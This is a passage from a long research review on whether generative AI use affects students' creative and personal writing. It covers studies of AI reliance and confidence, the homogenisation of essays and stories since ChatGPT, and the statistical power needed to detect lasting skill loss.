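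Six questions measured reliance on AI for literary writing, such as "I rely on AI tools to generate ideas for my literary writing assignments". Seven measured confidence in writing poetry, prose and short fiction, including whether students felt able to write an original story in their own voice. Students answered each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

Average reliance was 2.96 or 2.97 in every round, and average confidence stayed between 3.21 and 3.23 over the year. The students as a group did not lose confidence, but the study had no comparison group, so it is possible that a year of literature courses would have raised it if they had not had AI. Individual students' scores rose and fell, and Du and Yu analyse those changes.

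They used a random-intercept cross-lagged panel model. The idea is fairly simple. Suppose that over the four rounds Mira's confidence is 2.7, 2.0, 2.6 and 2.7, and her reliance is 3.4, 3.4, 3.8 and 3.4. Her classmate Leo's confidence stays near 4 and his reliance near 2.

The first step is to work out each student's usual level. Mira's is 2.5 for confidence and 3.5 for reliance. She is less confident than Leo and relies on AI more, but this lasting difference could come from their schooling, their personalities or how much they read as children. It doesn't reveal whether confidence affects reliance or the reverse, so the model sets it aside. (The real model estimates the usual levels instead of simply averaging, and also allows for changes in the whole group's average.)

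The second step is to subtract each student's usual level from their scores. Mira's confidence is 0.5 below her usual level in April, and her reliance is 0.3 above her usual level in September. Leo's scores barely differ from his usual levels, so he contributes almost nothing to the next step.

The third step is to test whether a student's departure from their usual level in one round predicts a departure on the other measure in the next. The model does this in both directions at once:

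reliance now = a × reliance last time + b × confidence last time + unexplained change

confidence now = c × confidence last time + d × reliance last time + unexplained change

Every term here is measured relative to the student's own usual level. The a and c terms matter because a student who relied on AI unusually heavily in April will often still be doing so in September, whatever their confidence. If b is negative, a drop in confidence predicts more reliance later, which fits the compensation account. If d is negative, more reliance predicts a drop in confidence later, which fits the erosion account.

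Du and Yu estimated b at −0.239, so Mira's half-point drop in confidence would predict reliance about 0.12 points higher in the next round. The table gives standardised estimates, which measure each change in standard deviations so that the two directions can be compared. Power is the chance that a study of this size would detect an effect as large as the estimate.

| Relationship | Estimate | p-value | Power with 387 students | Students needed for 80% power |
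|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence, then more reliance | −0.276 | below 0.001 | 100% | fewer than 150 |
| More reliance, then lower confidence | −0.085 | 0.072 | 53% | about 700 |
| Students who usually rely more are usually less confident | −0.342 | 0.133 | 44% | about 1,000 |

The first result supports compensation, but the practical effect is modest. The published variances imply that the within-student standard deviation of confidence is about three quarters of a point. A drop of that size predicts a rise in reliance of less than a fifth of a point on a five-point scale.

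People are likely to misread the second result. Du and Yu state plainly that it isn't evidence against erosion, since their study had little better than even odds of detecting an effect of that size. When they analysed only the 298 students with complete answers, the estimate was almost the same (−0.100) but the p-value was 0.037. The two analyses would lead to opposite conclusions if judged only by the conventional 0.05 threshold.

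The 53% power figure is less informative than it looks, because Du and Yu calculated it from the effect they had just estimated. A result that narrowly misses the significance threshold will nearly always have a calculated power near 50%. The margin of error is more useful. The standard error of 0.048 gives a 95% range from about −0.18 to +0.01, so the effect of reliance on confidence could be zero or about two thirds as strong as the main estimate for compensation.

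Du and Yu also compared the two estimates and found that the compensation effect was larger (p = 0.003). They limit this conclusion to the year they studied. Confidence may drop after one bad workshop, but losing it through lack of practice might take several years.

### How far to trust the compensation result

The model controls for lasting differences between students, its main advantage over an ordinary survey, but not for things that change during the year. Suppose a student takes a part-time job in April. She has less time to write, feels worse about her stories, and by September is using AI to meet deadlines. Her confidence fell before her reliance on AI rose, but the job caused both.

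The timing of the rounds makes this kind of explanation more plausible. Two of the gaps between rounds lasted about nine weeks and the third, over the summer, lasted about 21. The effect of confidence on later reliance was about the same size over the summer (−0.250) as in term time (−0.231). Du and Yu take this to mean that the effect survives a break in teaching. But the effect of a temporary dip in confidence should fade with time, so it should be weaker after the longer gap. A slow change in the student's life or interest in the course would fit the pattern at least as well.

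Both measures also come from the same questionnaire, so a student who feels low about her writing may describe herself as more dependent on AI even if she uses it no more than before. Logs of actual AI use would show whether her use had changed. The study didn't distinguish between using AI for grammar and using it for whole passages, so a rise in reliance could reflect many different changes in how a student writes.

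If both effects are real, lower confidence could lead to more reliance, which could lower confidence further. Du and Yu's estimates suggest that this cycle would be weak. A one-point drop in confidence predicts 0.24 points more reliance in the next round, which in turn predicts a further drop in confidence of only about 0.02 points in the round after. Even if reliance lowers confidence twice as much as they estimated, the further drop would be about 0.05 points.

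Du and Yu recommend that literature departments build students' confidence early in a course by having them complete ungraded drafts without AI and telling them specifically what worked in the parts they wrote themselves. This seems sensible, and it would give students practice, which matters if AI does reduce learning. But nobody in the study received this teaching, so we don't know whether it would raise confidence or reduce reliance.

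### Opinion, confidence and ability

Du and Yu's study did not measure how well anyone could write. A student's belief about what AI does to people, their confidence in their own writing, and the quality of what they write alone are different things, but research on AI often uses one as a proxy for another.

In an experiment with 82 people, reported in *When AI Sparks Less* (Endres, Schöttl and Baisch, 2026), using generative AI significantly reduced motivation, "domain-relevant skills" and "creativity-relevant skills", while people's ratings of their own creative performance did not change. The paper's title refers to self-perceived creativity, and Endres and colleagues interpret the results as a decline in people's perceptions of their own competence, so the experiment does not appear to show that people lost skills.

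A single experiment is unlikely to have eroded participants' skill. It is much more likely that they felt less skilled after watching a machine do the task quickly. That feeling may be worth worrying about, but researchers would have to test the participants' unaided work to find out whether it had got worse.

In the cover-letter experiments by Lira and colleagues, most outsiders predicted that practising alone would work better than practising with AI. One of them wrote that AI "essentially just gives them the answer". The people who practised with AI did better on the test, but they rated their own writing skill about the same as everyone else did, so their confidence did not reflect their improvement.

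Critics of AI often warn of an illusion of mastery, in which people mistake the chatbot's skill for their own. The people who had practised with the tool showed no sign of this either, but each of them had used it for only a few minutes on one letter. Students who get good marks for AI-assisted stories over a year might come to overestimate their own skill.

Questionnaires can also fail because of how they define success. Hossain (2026), in *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, surveyed 382 students at an American university about academic writing and sorted them into four types. About a third (34.3%) were "strategic" users, who used AI deliberately and questioned its output, and 4.5% were "dependent" on it. Yet the strategic users scored lowest on the questions about writing outcomes.

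Hossain traces this to the wording. Students responded to statements like "I use generative AI tools to achieve X", so a student who achieved X without AI would get a low score. The explanation is convincing, but it doesn't show that the strategic users wrote better than the others, because students reported their own outcomes. Du and Yu avoid the wording problem by asking students whether they can write an original story, without mentioning AI.

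Confidence matters to a writer even when it is a poor guide to ability. After a year of using a chatbot, Mira might write as well as before but be convinced that her own sentences are clumsy. If she then stopped writing stories, she would lose the practice she needs to keep improving, and a test at the end of the year would not show this.

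## Has student writing become more alike since ChatGPT?

Since ChatGPT's release, applicants to US universities have submitted personal statements with more varied vocabulary but more similar ideas, and amateur stories on Reddit have become more uniform in style. These collections show what people submit, whereas surveys record what people believe about their writing. But nobody knows how much AI help most of these writers had, so the collections are weak evidence of what they could write alone.

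### More varied words, more similar ideas

In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared personal statements from 372,793 applicants to four US universities, some written before ChatGPT's release and some after. Their earlier study compared human and GPT-4 writing in a set of 2,200 essays. In the newer study, real applicants submitted every essay, and the researchers inferred AI's influence from the dates.

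The researchers found that after ChatGPT's release, applicants used more varied words, but the sentences within each essay became closer in meaning, and so did the essays themselves. For example, an applicant might describe a grandfather's shop in plain, repetitive words, but mention a late bus, a broken till and counting change in three languages. A chatbot might revise this into three sentences about "resilience", "perseverance" and "tenacity". The vocabulary would be more varied, but all three sentences would make the same point, and so would many other applicants' essays.

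The researchers registered their prediction in advance, and the pattern held as the study grew. *Impersonal Statements*, the first version, covered 83,160 applicants, and a later version, *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, covered more than 160,000 essays. With samples this large, even a tiny shift would be statistically significant, so we can be more confident about the direction of the change than about its practical importance.

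In three controlled experiments, AI use produced the same pattern. In the version To Vima describes, students uploaded admissions essays from before 2022, and AI revised them or wrote replacements. Some participants were applicants from the large collection. Starting from an old essay keeps the writer and subject the same, which a comparison of different years can't do.

The experiments also suggested why variety in words no longer went with variety in ideas. When people write without AI, those who use more varied words also tend to express more varied ideas. In LLM writing, this link was weaker or reversed.

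This would explain the odd result that raters judged the later essays more creative. Rich vocabulary used to be a reasonable sign of a rich essay, and the raters still seemed to rely on it. To Vima reports that the raters were experts and that the variety of words predicted their ratings better than the variety of ideas did. An AI model trained on their ratings showed the same pattern. Moon and colleagues found that word variety dominated the judgments of both people and AI even when they read many essays together, which should make repeated ideas easier to notice.

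Admissions staff may respond less well to AI-like writing. Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, studied 81,663 applications to one selective, engineering-focused US university and estimated how much of each essay resembled AI text. Applicants with more AI-like essays were less likely to be admitted or waitlisted, even after the researchers allowed for grades and test scores. An applicant whose essay was 13% AI-like had predicted odds about 11% lower than an otherwise similar applicant with no detectable AI use. For poorer applicants, the odds were about 22% lower. This correlation may not be causal, because people who struggle to write about themselves may both use more AI and submit weaker essays.

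Some experienced readers have noticed a change. Will Geiger, who had read about 10,000 application essays before ChatGPT, began to see the same examples and words from different students after its release, according to The Hechinger Report. Geiger's impression fits the measurements, but readers who expect AI essays will probably find more of them. Sanibel Chai, a college-essay tutor quoted in Fortune (2023), tested ChatGPT and thought its worst failure was in self-reflection. Chai was judging essays written entirely by the chatbot, which are much easier to spot than student essays that a chatbot has polished.

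The shift was widespread but strongest among racial and linguistic minority applicants. They may have used more AI, or AI revision may have changed their writing more because it was less like a chatbot's to begin with. Lee and colleagues offer some support for the first explanation. They estimated that essays from the 2023–24 admissions cycle were 10.2% AI-like among applicants who received fee waivers because of financial need, and 8.0% among the rest. But income is only a rough stand-in for race or first language.

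### What a comparison of dates can show

A before-and-after comparison can show that a collection of texts changed, but to attribute the change to ChatGPT, researchers also need to estimate what would have happened without it. Suppose the average similarity of a university's essays was 0.50 in 2020, 0.52 in 2021, 0.54 in 2022 and 0.58 in 2024. Similarity was already rising by 0.02 a year, and at that rate it would have reached 0.58 in 2024 anyway. Comparing 2024 with the average for the first three years would wrongly attribute a rise of 0.06 to ChatGPT.

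Academic writing has become more alike. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained models to guess which of eight native-language groups an author belonged to from the abstract of a research paper. One model was right 72.8% of the time for papers up to 2015 and 63.3% for papers from 2023 to 2025. Most of the fall came before ChatGPT, in the years when machine translation improved sharply. The further fall after 2022 could be due to chance.

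Utami and Sasano had 400 abstracts for each period, so they could easily have missed a modest recent decline. When they had recent LLMs rewrite the abstracts, traces of the writers' native languages faded more than they had over the whole study period. They conclude that LLMs amplify an existing trend, which seems right.

Lee and colleagues found a similar trend in admissions essays. In 2020, applicants with and without fee waivers differed in vocabulary and in how complex their writing was. By 2024, the two groups' averages were close. The gap began narrowing before ChatGPT and narrowed faster after 2023, but the data include only one full admissions cycle after ChatGPT's release.

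Group averages can also converge without individuals' writing becoming more alike. Suppose three richer applicants average 14, 18 and 22 words per sentence, and three poorer ones average 12, 16 and 20. The group averages are 18 and 16. If the applicants in each group later average 12, 18 and 24 words, the gap between the groups is gone, but the individual applicants are further apart than before. Moon and colleagues compared essays with one another, so their results are better evidence of homogenisation.

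### Stories on Reddit

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, contains the closest thing to a before-and-after study of fiction. Its more than 880,000 texts include 318,490 stories of at least 200 words that people posted on Reddit's r/WritingPrompts forum between January 2018 and November 2024. The others include 379,583 local news articles from the website Patch and 80,238 abstracts of computer science papers.

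They scored the complexity of every text and calculated the variance of each month's scores, which measures how spread out the scores were. A low variance means people wrote at similar levels of complexity. They then checked whether the variance jumped when ChatGPT appeared and whether its trend changed afterwards.

| Texts | Trend before ChatGPT | Jump at ChatGPT's release | Trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
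| Reddit stories | Roughly flat | Upwards, but could be chance (p = 0.102) | Clearly downwards |
| Local news | Slightly upwards | Large drop | Downwards, but only just significant (p = 0.049) |
| Research abstracts | Downwards | None (p = 0.699) | Downwards, nearly three times as fast |

Sourati and colleagues report that variety in writing dropped sharply when ChatGPT arrived. Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) repeats this, but the drop was sudden only in the local news articles. Thousands of local reporters are unlikely to have changed how they wrote within weeks, so something else may have changed at Patch. Variety in the stories and abstracts declined gradually, as one would expect if people took up chatbots over several years.

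Scimex also reports that LLM use reduced the complexity of language. In *Is AI making everyone's writing the same?*, Newcomb (2026) reports that Sourati rejected this interpretation, saying that writing had become less diverse, not simpler. A forum where half the stories are very plain and half very ornate could have the same average complexity as a less diverse one where every story is in between.

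Sourati and colleagues also tested whether the share of AI-written stories, as estimated by detection software, predicted later falls in variety. It did for the Reddit stories, but the test is fragile because it used the previous 20 months of both measurements to predict each month, which meant estimating about 40 numbers from 63 months of data. ChatGPT existed for only the last two years of the period studied.

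The rewriting experiment is more convincing. Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories from before ChatGPT. When the prompt asked only for corrections to grammar and syntax, all three models reduced the variance in complexity by about a quarter. When it asked for rephrasing, the reduction ranged from 16% with Gemini, which could be chance, to 51% with Llama 3. However, Llama 3's grammar corrections made the research abstracts more varied. These models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

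The results for stories concern only style. Two stories can be equally complex and otherwise have nothing in common, so the decline on Reddit doesn't show that plots or characters became more alike. The forum's writers are also hobbyists of all ages, not a sample of students. Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of student fiction, fan fiction or competition entries. Competition entries would be especially useful because the same competition often runs every year with similar rules.

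### Losing traces of the writer

Sourati and colleagues also studied what AI editing removes. They used texts by people whose age, gender, politics, personality, empathy or moral values were known from other sources, and trained software to predict these traits from the writing. They then had LLMs rewrite the texts and ran the same software on the new versions. The table gives the software's F1 scores, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect.

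| Trait | Original text | AI-rewritten text | Random guessing | Share of the advantage over guessing that was lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political affiliation | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

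Newcomb's figure of about 6% understates the loss because it is roughly the average fall in the whole score, most of which the software could earn by guessing. The software lost between a third and most of its advantage over guessing when it predicted the writers' traits. It also tended to mistake the writers of the rewritten texts for people who were older, male, politically liberal, more morally concerned and less empathic.

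Part of the loss may come from the software, which was trained on the original texts and then tested on rewritten ones. Software trained on rewritten texts might detect traces that survive in another form. Some of the links that Sourati and colleagues describe as erased also barely changed. The correlation between extraversion and pronoun use, for instance, fell only from 0.064 in the original texts to 0.055 in the rewritten ones, though the second figure is no longer statistically significant.

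These predictions are about groups, so they don't directly measure a writer's individual voice. A person could sound ten years older and still have an unmistakable voice. But age and personality affect how people write, so an edit that hides signs of them probably removes some of the voice too.

### Other explanations for the convergence

The experiments show that AI can make admissions essays more alike, but not how much of the real change between years came from AI. Four other explanations are worth checking.

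The first is that the collections contain some essays written entirely by AI, which are extremely alike, while everyone else writes as before. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) measured how widely essays differ in meaning. Essays people wrote with an ordinary chatbot scored 0.188 and those people wrote alone scored 0.179, so using the chatbot did not make essays more alike. Essays written entirely by AI scored 0.065.

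If a fifth of applicants submitted essays like these, only 4% of all pairs would consist of two AI essays. Assuming an AI essay differs from a human one as much as two human essays differ from each other, the average difference across the collection would fall by about 2.5%. If half the applicants submitted such essays, it would fall by about 16%. A minority of applicants could therefore make the collection modestly more alike even if the others wrote as they did before.

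Essays written entirely by AI were probably uncommon at the university that Lee and colleagues studied. Their detector estimated that the average essay in 2024 was 8% to 10% AI-like, but it gave 3% to 5% for essays from before ChatGPT, which is its margin of error. About 40% of the 2024 essays showed no sign of AI. Partial help seems more likely than copying whole essays, although a careful student could edit a chatbot's essay until the detector missed it.

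Universities may also have changed their questions. In June 2023 the Supreme Court stopped them from considering race in admissions, and some rewrote their supplementary essay questions in response. But applicants usually submit their main personal statement through the Common App, a shared application form with broad questions. In Lee and colleagues' data, the most popular of eight questions invited an essay on any topic, so a reworded question would have had little effect on applicants who chose it.

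The ruling could still have changed what applicants wrote. It came just before the first full admissions cycle with ChatGPT and mainly affected minority applicants, whose essays changed most. But its effect on content seems small. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *A year after affirmative action ban, how students are pitching themselves*, about 12% of applicants from underrepresented groups used at least one of 38 identity-related phrases that year, roughly 1% fewer than the year before. Counting phrases would miss subtler changes, such as describing a neighbourhood without naming a community. There is no obvious reason the ruling would also have made vocabulary more varied.

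A third possibility is that different people applied. Many universities stopped requiring admissions tests during the pandemic. Researchers can't follow the same writers from year to year, because each applicant normally writes only one personal statement. An earlier version of the Moon study reports checks that ruled out pre-existing trends and pandemic effects, though "ruled out" may be too strong for checks of this kind. But if easier entry requirements attracted people from more varied backgrounds, we would expect their essays to become more varied rather than more alike.

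Coaching is the hardest explanation to separate from AI. Admissions coaches and advice websites have long taught applicants to tell a story of hardship and growth, and Lee and colleagues suggest that coaching, standardised preparation and AI may all have contributed to the narrowing gap between richer and poorer applicants. Coaching could explain why essays were converging before 2022. It is less able to explain a faster change afterwards, unless many more students suddenly got a coach. In a sense they did, because chatbots give free advice to students who could not afford a tutor.

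AI therefore probably caused a good part of the change in admissions essays after 2022, but not all of it, and nobody has measured its share. The evidence for the Reddit stories is weaker because it includes no group like the applicants who took part in both the real admissions process and the experiments.

### Similar texts from unchanged writers

None of these studies tested how students write unaided. Suppose one class wrote personal statements in 2021, another wrote them with a chatbot in 2025, and the second set was more alike. Without a chatbot, the 2025 class might write essays as varied as the 2021 class's, or they might not. We couldn't tell which from the submitted essays.

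AI editing can push texts in a common direction without their writers' involvement, as it did when Abdulhai and colleagues had LLMs revise student essays from 2021. Supervised essays on the same questions from before and after 2022 would be much better evidence about students' writing ability.

For similar reasons, the rise of words typical of chatbots shows little about how people themselves write. Utami and Sasano cite research that found the use of words such as "delve" and "intricate" in academic papers rose by more than 1,000% between 2022 and 2024, and Slashdot's *Is ChatGPT Changing How You're Writing?* (2026) reports a similar rise in certain words across the web. Chatbots may have written many of the sentences in both cases.

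Unscripted speech is more informative because people don't usually consult a chatbot while talking. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues analysed 737,083 hours of conversation from 824,634 podcast episodes, after screening out scripted speech. Words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, including "delve", "showcase", "boast" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common after its release.

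To estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT, the researchers used a synthetic control, a forecast that combines comparison cases which moved in step with the case being studied before an event. This is more reliable than comparing two dates, because a word that was already becoming fashionable would keep rising in the forecast too. Some hosts may still have prepared with a chatbot and repeated its phrases from memory, which the screening could easily miss.

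Yakura and colleagues also ran a preregistered experiment with 496 people. After a brief conversation with a chatbot, participants started using its words. They still did so after an unrelated task meant to distract them, and they favoured its words when they had to choose between alternatives. The effect carried over beyond the conversation, but the experiment tested this over a much shorter period than the month that Liu and colleagues waited before their last test.

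People have always borrowed words from books, television and one another, and picking up a word is not a loss of skill. A rise in a handful of words also doesn't show that speech as a whole has become more alike, because speakers might add "meticulous" to their vocabulary without dropping any other words.

People also absorb words much more easily than ways of building a story. In the cover-letter experiments, people picked up visible formatting, such as headings, from AI more than anything else. The evidence that people's ideas stay more alike after they stop using ChatGPT is much weaker, and comes mostly from tasks that ask them to list uses for objects. If AI habits are entering the fiction people write without AI, they will probably show up first in word choice and punctuation, and only later, if at all, in plots.

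## Can the existing studies detect lasting skill loss?

Existing studies could detect a large loss of skill that appears within a few weeks, but they would probably miss one that is modest or slow. The collections of admissions essays and Reddit stories are big enough and cover enough years, but nobody knows which texts people wrote without AI. In the experiments that gave people AI and then took it away, the researchers knew who had help and when, but most were small, short or both.

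### How many people does a trial need?

Researchers usually plan for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it is real. To compare two equal groups at the usual threshold of p < 0.05, they need about this many people in each group:

n = 16 / d²

Here d is the effect size, the gap between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or 15.7, rounded up. An observed gap has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant. If the true gap is that big, about half of all trials will fall short by chance, so the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger for four trials in five to detect it. The 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both groups' averages.

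*The As-If Machine* (2026) used the same arithmetic to plan its experiments, which tested whether personalised AI scenarios make policy risks feel closer. It aimed for 300 people per group to have 80% power to detect an effect of 0.23, and the rule gives 302.

Because the formula squares d, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. The table shows the number needed for each effect, and how often a trial with 30 people per group would detect it.

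| True effect (d) | People needed per group | Chance of detection with 30 per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 64 | 48% |
| 0.3 | 178 | 21% |
| 0.2 | 400 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 7% |

With 30 people per group, the smallest effect a trial can detect with 80% power is about 0.73 standard deviations. In the earlier example, Mira finished four marks behind the control group. If students' marks have a standard deviation of 10, that is an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, and a trial would need 100 students in each group to detect it with the same power.

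The true effect of a year with a chatbot could well be smaller than that. Contractor and Reyes cite a review of 747 randomised trials in education whose median effect was 0.10. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, recommends designing studies to detect effects of 0.1 to 0.2, which would take thousands of students. Fan's reanalysis of 181 university students' chatbot conversations and grades could not reliably detect differences between kinds of user at any plausible effect size.

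Strömberg and colleagues found much larger losses in Chinese pupils' exam results, of about 1.4 standard deviations, or roughly half that by the more usual measure, which uses the spread of marks within a single subject. A trial with 30 people per group would probably detect a loss of that size. So the experiment by Liu and colleagues is reasonable evidence that using ChatGPT for five days does not cause such a large loss. But the Chinese pupils' losses took about six months to build up.

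The next table applies the rule to the main experiments that tested people without AI afterwards.

| Experiment | People per group | Smallest effect with 80% power | Longest delay before an unaided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | About 30 | 0.73 | A month |
| Contractor and Reyes | About 105 | 0.39 | A week |
| Kumar and colleagues, object uses | About 153 | 0.32 | A minute |
| Kumar and colleagues, word puzzles | About 213 | 0.27 | A minute |
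| Lira and colleagues, first experiment | About 746 | 0.15 | A day |

None of these experiments had both several hundred people per group and a delay of more than a day. Fan cites a trial with a longer delay, but it tested what students remembered rather than how they wrote. In that trial, 120 students took a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower.

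Small trials can also overstate the effects they find. With 30 people per group, a difference between groups must exceed about half a standard deviation to be statistically significant. If the true loss is 0.2 standard deviations, any significant result showing a loss will be at least 2.5 times the true size. This is probably a common problem in research on AI and learning, since Fan cites a review of 56 studies in which only 21% met minimum requirements for statistical power.

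Testing everyone before the trial starts can reduce the number of people needed. If scores on the first and last stories have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first story cuts the number needed by about half, from 400 per group to about 200. The correlation is probably lower than that, because a good idea can raise a student's score on just one story. With a correlation of 0.4, the reduction is only 16%, so it would be better to collect two or three stories from each student at the start.

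Testing whether beginners lose more skill than experienced writers requires a much bigger trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) says such comparisons need about four times the usual sample, or 1,600 people per group for an effect of 0.2.

### What a gap that isn't significant shows

Suppose a trial with 30 people per group finds that former chatbot users score 0.3 standard deviations lower than the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8 lower to 0.2 higher. This result is compatible with a severe loss, no loss or a small gain, so a newspaper would not be justified in reporting either "no significant harm" or "signs of decline".

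The same problem affects claims that people return to normal. When Liu and colleagues took ChatGPT away, the former users' novelty scores on the object task were still half a standard deviation above the control group's (p = 0.053). They count this as a return to the average level, but the true advantage could have been anything from about zero to a full standard deviation.

Researchers can use an equivalence test to show that any change in skill is too small to matter. They decide in advance on the smallest loss that would matter, say 0.2 standard deviations, and then check whether the data rule out differences larger than that in either direction. If there is truly no difference, the test needs about 430 people per group for 80% power, slightly more than are needed to detect a loss of 0.2. No experiment on creative work after AI use has had close to that many people per group.

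Like Du and Yu, *Fluency Without Evidence* (2026) does not treat an unclear result as proof of no effect. In its small classroom study, students' critical thinking scores rose by 1.95 points, with a confidence interval from −0.70 to 4.59. Students started at 81% of the usable range, so they also had little room to improve.

### Why 465 pairs are not 465 people

The 31 students in Liu and colleagues' ChatGPT group give 465 pairs of answers, but each student appears in 30 of them, so the pairs are not independent. The size of the error from treating them as independent depends on how much writers vary in how closely their texts resemble other people's.

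An invented example shows how much this matters. Say that the similarities of individual pairs have a standard deviation of 0.10, and therefore a variance of 0.01. How typical each writer is accounts for 40% of that variance, or 0.002 for each of the two writers in a pair, and the remaining 0.006 is particular to the pair. Treating the pairs as independent gives the average a standard error of 0.10 / √465 = 0.0046. The correct variance of the average is

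4 × 0.002 / 31 + 0.006 / 465 = 0.00027

and its square root, the standard error, is 0.0165, about three and a half times as large. If two groups of 31 differed in similarity by 0.02, the naive test would give p = 0.002 and the correct one p = 0.39.

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the first term, which shrinks only when more writers take part. Contractor and Reyes avoided the worst of the problem by calculating one average similarity per student. These averages still partly depend on one another, because each student's essay affects every other student's average.

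A better test is to split the 61 lists at random into groups of 31 and 30, calculate the gap in similarity, and repeat this 10,000 times. If 800 of the random splits produce a gap at least as large as the real one, p is 0.08. Liu and colleagues report p ≤ 0.001 for the gap in similarity a month after students last used ChatGPT, and they could check that result this way with their existing data.

### Testing the right thing at the right time

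Many experiments can't detect skill loss of any size because they never test people without AI. The story experiments by Doshi and Hauser and by Hosanagar and Ahn both ended while writers still had AI help. Reviews can obscure this problem by combining such experiments with ones that do test people without AI. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) pools ten studies of programming students, some of whom still had AI during the test. The average effect on learning was 0.14, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.47.

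Other studies, such as Kumar and colleagues' experiments, had no test at the start. Contractor and Reyes tested students' knowledge of the topic beforehand but did not collect an essay. They could therefore show that students with AI ended up ahead, but not whether anyone's writing had become worse.

Testing people at the start of a study is not enough to show that AI caused a decline in skill unless there is also a comparison group. The well-known fall in endoscopists' detection rates came from a before-and-after study. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports critics' objections that the patients differed between the two periods in ways that affect detection, that only 19 doctors took part, and that related measures, such as the number of growths found per examination, did not clearly fall. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a four-week study of dialogues with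 AI in which people's accuracy just after the dialogues declined from week to week. Without a group that never used AI, nobody can tell whether AI caused the decline or people grew tired of the exercise.

Timing is harder to get right. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (Macnamara, Berber and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on skills that people stop using. Mental skills fade faster than physical ones, and a person can lose one part of a skill while still doing the job every day. Airline pilots who had flown mostly on autopilot could still scan the instruments and handle the controls fairly well, but they were much worse at keeping track of where the plane was and what to do next. A student who has let a chatbot plan every story for a year might similarly still write clean sentences but be worse at planning a plot. An eight-sentence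 test would miss that loss, but a test that asks for a complete plot might detect it.

*Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* is an example of a proper follow-up. It tested novices before training, straight afterwards and a year later, when they had kept about 76% of their gain in speed and about 60% of their gain in rated quality. This loss occurred without AI, so a writing trial needs a control group that keeps practising. Students who stop writing over a summer may lose some skill whether or not they used a chatbot.

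Asking people whether their skills have declined can't replace testing them. Macnamara and colleagues point out that someone who keeps producing good work with AI has little reason to notice a loss. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) adds that professionals often play down their own decline, so it asked about their efforts to maintain their skills instead. That avoids one bias, but people can still lose some of a skill they are trying to maintain.

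### Who stays in the trial, and what they really do

Control groups don't always stay away from AI. Contractor and Reyes had two supervisors in each room and asked students to put their phones away, yet a detector still classified 12.8% of the control group's text as AI-generated. Some of that text may have been misclassified, perhaps because some students' natural style resembles a chatbot's. The share would surely be higher in a year-long trial that let students write at home.

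The gap between the groups shrinks when people in the control group also use chatbots. If 90% of the AI group and 50% of the control group use one, the difference in use is only 40 percentage points, so a true effect of 0.2 shows up as roughly 0.08. The trial then needs about 2,500 people per group to detect it, instead of 400.

Assigning whole classes to one condition makes it harder for friends to share a chatbot, but the trial then needs more students. Students in the same class have the same teacher, so their scores tend to be similar. If 10% of the variation in scores lies between classes, 25 students in a class provide about as much information as seven or eight unrelated students. A trial that needed 400 people per group with individual assignment would need about 1,360, or 55 classes per group.

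Dropouts can make AI appear to harm students' writing when it has had no effect. Suppose two groups of 100 students both average 50 marks for unaided stories. If 20 weaker writers, who average 40, leave the control group because they don't want to go a term without AI, the remaining 80 average 52.5, and the AI group appears to have fallen behind by 2.5 marks. In Du and Yu's survey, 92 of 390 students missed at least one round, though those who left had started with similar scores to those who stayed. Contractor and Reyes kept 96.7% of their students, partly by paying $50 to those who attended both sessions and $5 to those who attended only one.

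Practice can also distort the results. The former ChatGPT users in the study by Kosmyna and colleagues wrote their last essay on a question they had already answered. Contractor and Reyes wrote two questions on each topic and randomly chose which one each student answered first, so a difference in difficulty could not favour one session. Over a year, every supervised story is also practice at writing alone, so frequent tests would partly protect the AI group from the loss the trial is meant to measure.

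Some researchers test so many outcomes that one or more could easily look significant by chance. With 11 independent tests and no real effects, the chance that at least one gives p < 0.05 is 43%. Liu and colleagues compared the two groups' creativity scores 11 times after ChatGPT was taken away. Two of the differences were significant, but neither would remain so after the simplest correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends naming one main outcome before the trial begins. For fiction, that might be the average rating of a story written under supervision, given by readers who don't know which writers had AI.

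Studies often use paid adults in place of students. Kumar and colleagues and Lira and colleagues both recruited participants online, and these people have little reason to care about becoming better writers. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, found only 20 papers with strong causal evidence about AI in schools, and none of them studied pupils in American schools. They note that much of the research covers adults or a single session of about 20 minutes. The November update, Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), counts 52 papers, and five of the new ones are about pupils in American schools.

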